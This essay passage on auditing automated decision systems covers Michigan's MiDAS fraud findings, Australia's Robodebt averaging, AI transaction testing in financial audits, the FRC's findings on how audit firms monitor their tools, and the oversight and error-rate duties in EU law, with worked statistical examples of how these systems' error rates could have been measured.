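Without a human baseline, an auditor can still judge whether a tool is good enough for its job, but can't accept a claim that it is better than the people it replaced. For any other missing figure, the auditor can assume the worst value that the known figures allow. If the tool would still be acceptable at that value, the organisation needn't spend money measuring the figure. If not, the auditor can insist that the organisation measure it.

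### Michigan's fraud determinations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system compared records from claimants, employers and other agencies. When it found a discrepancy, the agency sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Failing to return the questionnaire, or giving certain answers, led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's summary of an appeal court's opinion, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system also started collecting the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that this included intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

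The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and several reviews followed. FOX 17 (2015) reported that the agency had withdrawn cases from court hearings so that its staff could recheck them. The Associated Press (2017) reported on a first review of decisions the computer had made alone. The full review is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

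| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from hearings (September 2015) | 7,328 | 92% |
| First review, computer alone (January 2017) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, computer then investigator (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases (August 2017) | 62,784 | 70% |

The full review covered only people who hadn't appealed. According to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, the agency overturned 43,928 of the fraud findings against them and had to refund $20.8 million.

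The share overturned is one minus precision, not the false-alarm rate, which cannot be calculated without knowing how many honest claimants the system did not flag. None of these reviews looked for fraud the system had missed, so its detection rate is also unknown.

Part of the problem was the error class. In most of the reversals, the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so the system detected overpayments much better than the table suggests. But the agency used it to detect fraud, which requires intent, and a discrepancy between two records is poor evidence of intent. An auditor who asked in 2013 what made a case faulty would have found that the system had little information about intent, which was the part of the definition that justified a penalty.

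The agency overturned a smaller share, 44%, of the findings that had gone to an investigator. The difference from 85% doesn't measure the effect of their help, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases investigators saw. Even so, a 44% reversal rate shows that sending a case to a person was a weak safeguard.

The most useful measurement would have been to check a random sample of fraud findings before the agency sent out any penalties. If 85% were wrong from the start, a sample of 50 would typically have contained 42 or 43 wrong ones. Finding 42 would have given a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 92% for the error rate, which was more than enough reason to stop the launch. The agency could have done this check in October 2013, 22 months before it switched the feature off.

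Instead, the available figures gave conflicting impressions of the system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the appeals backlog grew to more than 26,000 cases by April 2015. This was a warning, but those cases were still undecided, so the backlog couldn't show how many findings were wrong. Meanwhile, SBAM reports that the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which would have looked like a great success to anyone judging the system by the money it brought in.

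### Robodebt and averaged income

MiDAS also spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over its weeks, as the district court describes in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (vLex). An Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, relied on the same idea. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported on it in July 2023.

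Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods, often a whole year. A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who claim benefits often have irregular work.

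Before Robodebt, an officer would investigate a mismatch with tax records and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch instead. If recipients didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that were sometimes several years old, the system could calculate a debt from the averaged income. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the recipient.

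This shift also corrupts the records an auditor would use. If an agency treats silence as confirmation, it records false alarms as correct findings. Suppose it sends 1,000 debt notices, 600 of them wrong, and 150 of the people who received a wrong one appeal and win. The agency can report that only 15% of its notices were overturned, even though 60% were wrong. In Michigan, many people may not have known they could appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify accused claimants properly in 2014.

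Australia could easily have measured its false alarms in 2015, the year before the scheme expanded nationwide. Officers had been investigating the same kind of mismatch for years, so the department had files with payroll records showing what people had earned each fortnight. It could have found both error rates before anyone received a letter by applying averaging to a few hundred of these files and comparing the results with the officers' findings. After the launch, officers could have obtained payroll records for a random sample of debts each month, including debts nobody had disputed.

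The inquiry found that the scheme was also unlawful. A more accurate formula would have reduced the number of false debts, but the government would still have needed legal authority to use it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from around 433,000 people.

### Testing every transaction in a financial audit

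Financial auditors have traditionally examined a sample of a company's transactions. Software now lets them run a test on every transaction. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) gives the example of KPMG, whose AI scores millions of entries and flags unusual ones for auditors.

Automated checking tools help most with finding rare errors. Suppose a company's accounts have a million entries, and an auditor compares a random 60 with the underlying invoices and contracts. If 5% of all entries are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 entries are wrong, the chance is 0.6%. A tool that checks every entry and detects 80% of the faulty ones would flag 80 of the 100.

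Checking every entry also produces many exceptions, the auditors' term for items that fail a test and need an explanation. If the tool flags 0.5% of sound entries, it will raise about 5,000 false alarms along with the 80 real ones. Investigating them all at 15 minutes each would take around 1,270 hours. At the same false-alarm rate, a sample of 60 entries would produce any false alarms less than a third of the time. The full check produces more because it covers nearly 17,000 times as many entries, not because the tool is less accurate.

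An audit team that can't investigate 5,080 exceptions may check a random 100 and find that 98 are harmless. The remaining 4,980 would still contain about 78 faulty entries, so dismissing them would be a mistake. The team could raise the threshold or rank the exceptions by size and risk, but it would then miss more faulty entries. An article from the accounting firm PKF on Mondaq describes a company where some flagged transactions turned out to reflect normal business complexity.

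A tool that tests every transaction can still miss errors. The tool in the example passes 20 faulty entries, and nobody will look at them again if the auditors treat the whole ledger as tested. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), notes that newer AI tools can cover entire populations but may provide less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional audit work does.

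### What the FRC found about measurement

The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, a regulator, examined how the six largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before using it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. But none had formal monitoring to quantify how the tools affected audit quality.

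The firms mostly counted how many teams used their more popular tools, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets. These numbers can show that auditors have adopted a tool, but not that they find more misstatements with it. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents, although others explained them in training or guidance. Most firms retested a tool only when it changed, which would catch a faulty update but not a change in the companies they audit. One firm required a new test at least every three years.

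The firms supplied most of this information in 2024 and told the FRC that they wanted to develop their monitoring, so some may have started measuring since. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC says that monitoring a tool's performance and its effect on audit quality may provide valuable information. The guidance sets no maximum error rate and leaves the tolerance for mistakes to the firms' professional judgement. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July 2026, reports that AI-based transaction scoring is increasingly common, but that inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI on audits. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI.

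The March guidance also allows firms to accept a higher risk of mistakes from an AI tool if the overall risk of a bad audit would still be lower than with other methods. The rule is sensible, but a firm can't apply it reliably without comparing the methods. The FRC warns that a numerical comparison may be impossible in some cases. For tools that flag individual transactions, a firm could plant known misstatements in copies of old ledgers, have one team use the traditional sample and another use the tool, and count what each team reports. The comparison should include the exceptions that the team with the tool didn't have time to investigate.

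### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)). Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

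These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring and public services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although much of the bias arises in the deployer's organisation. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person has to review. They argue that deployers should therefore also have to make their staff aware of the bias.

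Some automated checks may fall outside these rules. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The Act also covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the definition covers the credit-scoring system in a European court case about the German company SCHUFA, and a formula as simple as Robodebt's might not meet it either.

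The SCHUFA case concerned a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even though a person formally makes that choice. If the record of overrides shows that staff almost never depart from a score, the organisation will therefore find it harder to argue that people are making the decisions.

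### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU requires some organisations to publish figures about their automated checks. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, online services that moderate content must report at least once a year on any automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Small companies are generally exempt. Very large platforms have to report every six months and, under Article 42, break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The breakdown is useful because a good average can hide poor performance in a language with few users.

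The Act itself doesn't define the rate of error. It could be the share of removals that were wrong, the share of lawful posts that the tool removed (the false-alarm rate) or the share of unlawful posts that it missed. If a platform's tool removes a million posts, users appeal against 50,000 of the removals and the platform restores 20,000, the platform could report an error rate of 2% of removals or 40% of appeals. Both figures depend on how many users appeal, as in Michigan, and neither is the false-alarm rate. A regulator would learn more from random samples of removed posts and of posts the tool left up, with counts for each language.

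### Whether awareness can be verified without a test

The AI Act's awareness duty raises a different difficulty, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might only add a notice warning users about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They write that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether a warning changed anything. The experiments described earlier support their argument, because people who had learned about automation bias overlooked as many problems that the tool hadn't flagged as people who hadn't learned about it.

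But Laux and Ruschemeier see serious obstacles to testing. One wrong decision can't prove automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the tool. Recreating the working conditions in an experiment after something has gone wrong would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. They think it more practical for experts to review the instructions, the training and the records of past decisions, including time stamps that might reveal inattention.

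In some cases there is also no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness standard, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. It is then unclear whether an overseer who accepts the result has made a mistake.

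These objections are persuasive when a court has to explain a single past decision, but weaker when a regulator wants to know whether oversight works in an organisation still using the tool. The organisation can plant wrong verdicts in current work, as described earlier, and choose cases where the right answer is clear. Fifty wrong verdicts would be enough for a rough result. If overseers caught 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 44%, so the regulator could reject a claim that they catch most of the tool's mistakes. The organisation would also need to include correct verdicts, because overseers who reject everything would catch all 50. The correct verdicts would help reveal excessive distrust of the tool, which Laux and Ruschemeier warn the Act may encourage providers to create.

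Such a test takes staff time, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect little willingness to require one for every high-risk system. A regulator could start with the records and order a test where wrong decisions would do the most harm. Time stamps can show that an overseer who approved a 20-page file in four seconds didn't read it. But an overseer who kept the file open for ten minutes may still have accepted whatever the tool recommended, and only a case with a known answer can show whether they would have noticed a mistake.
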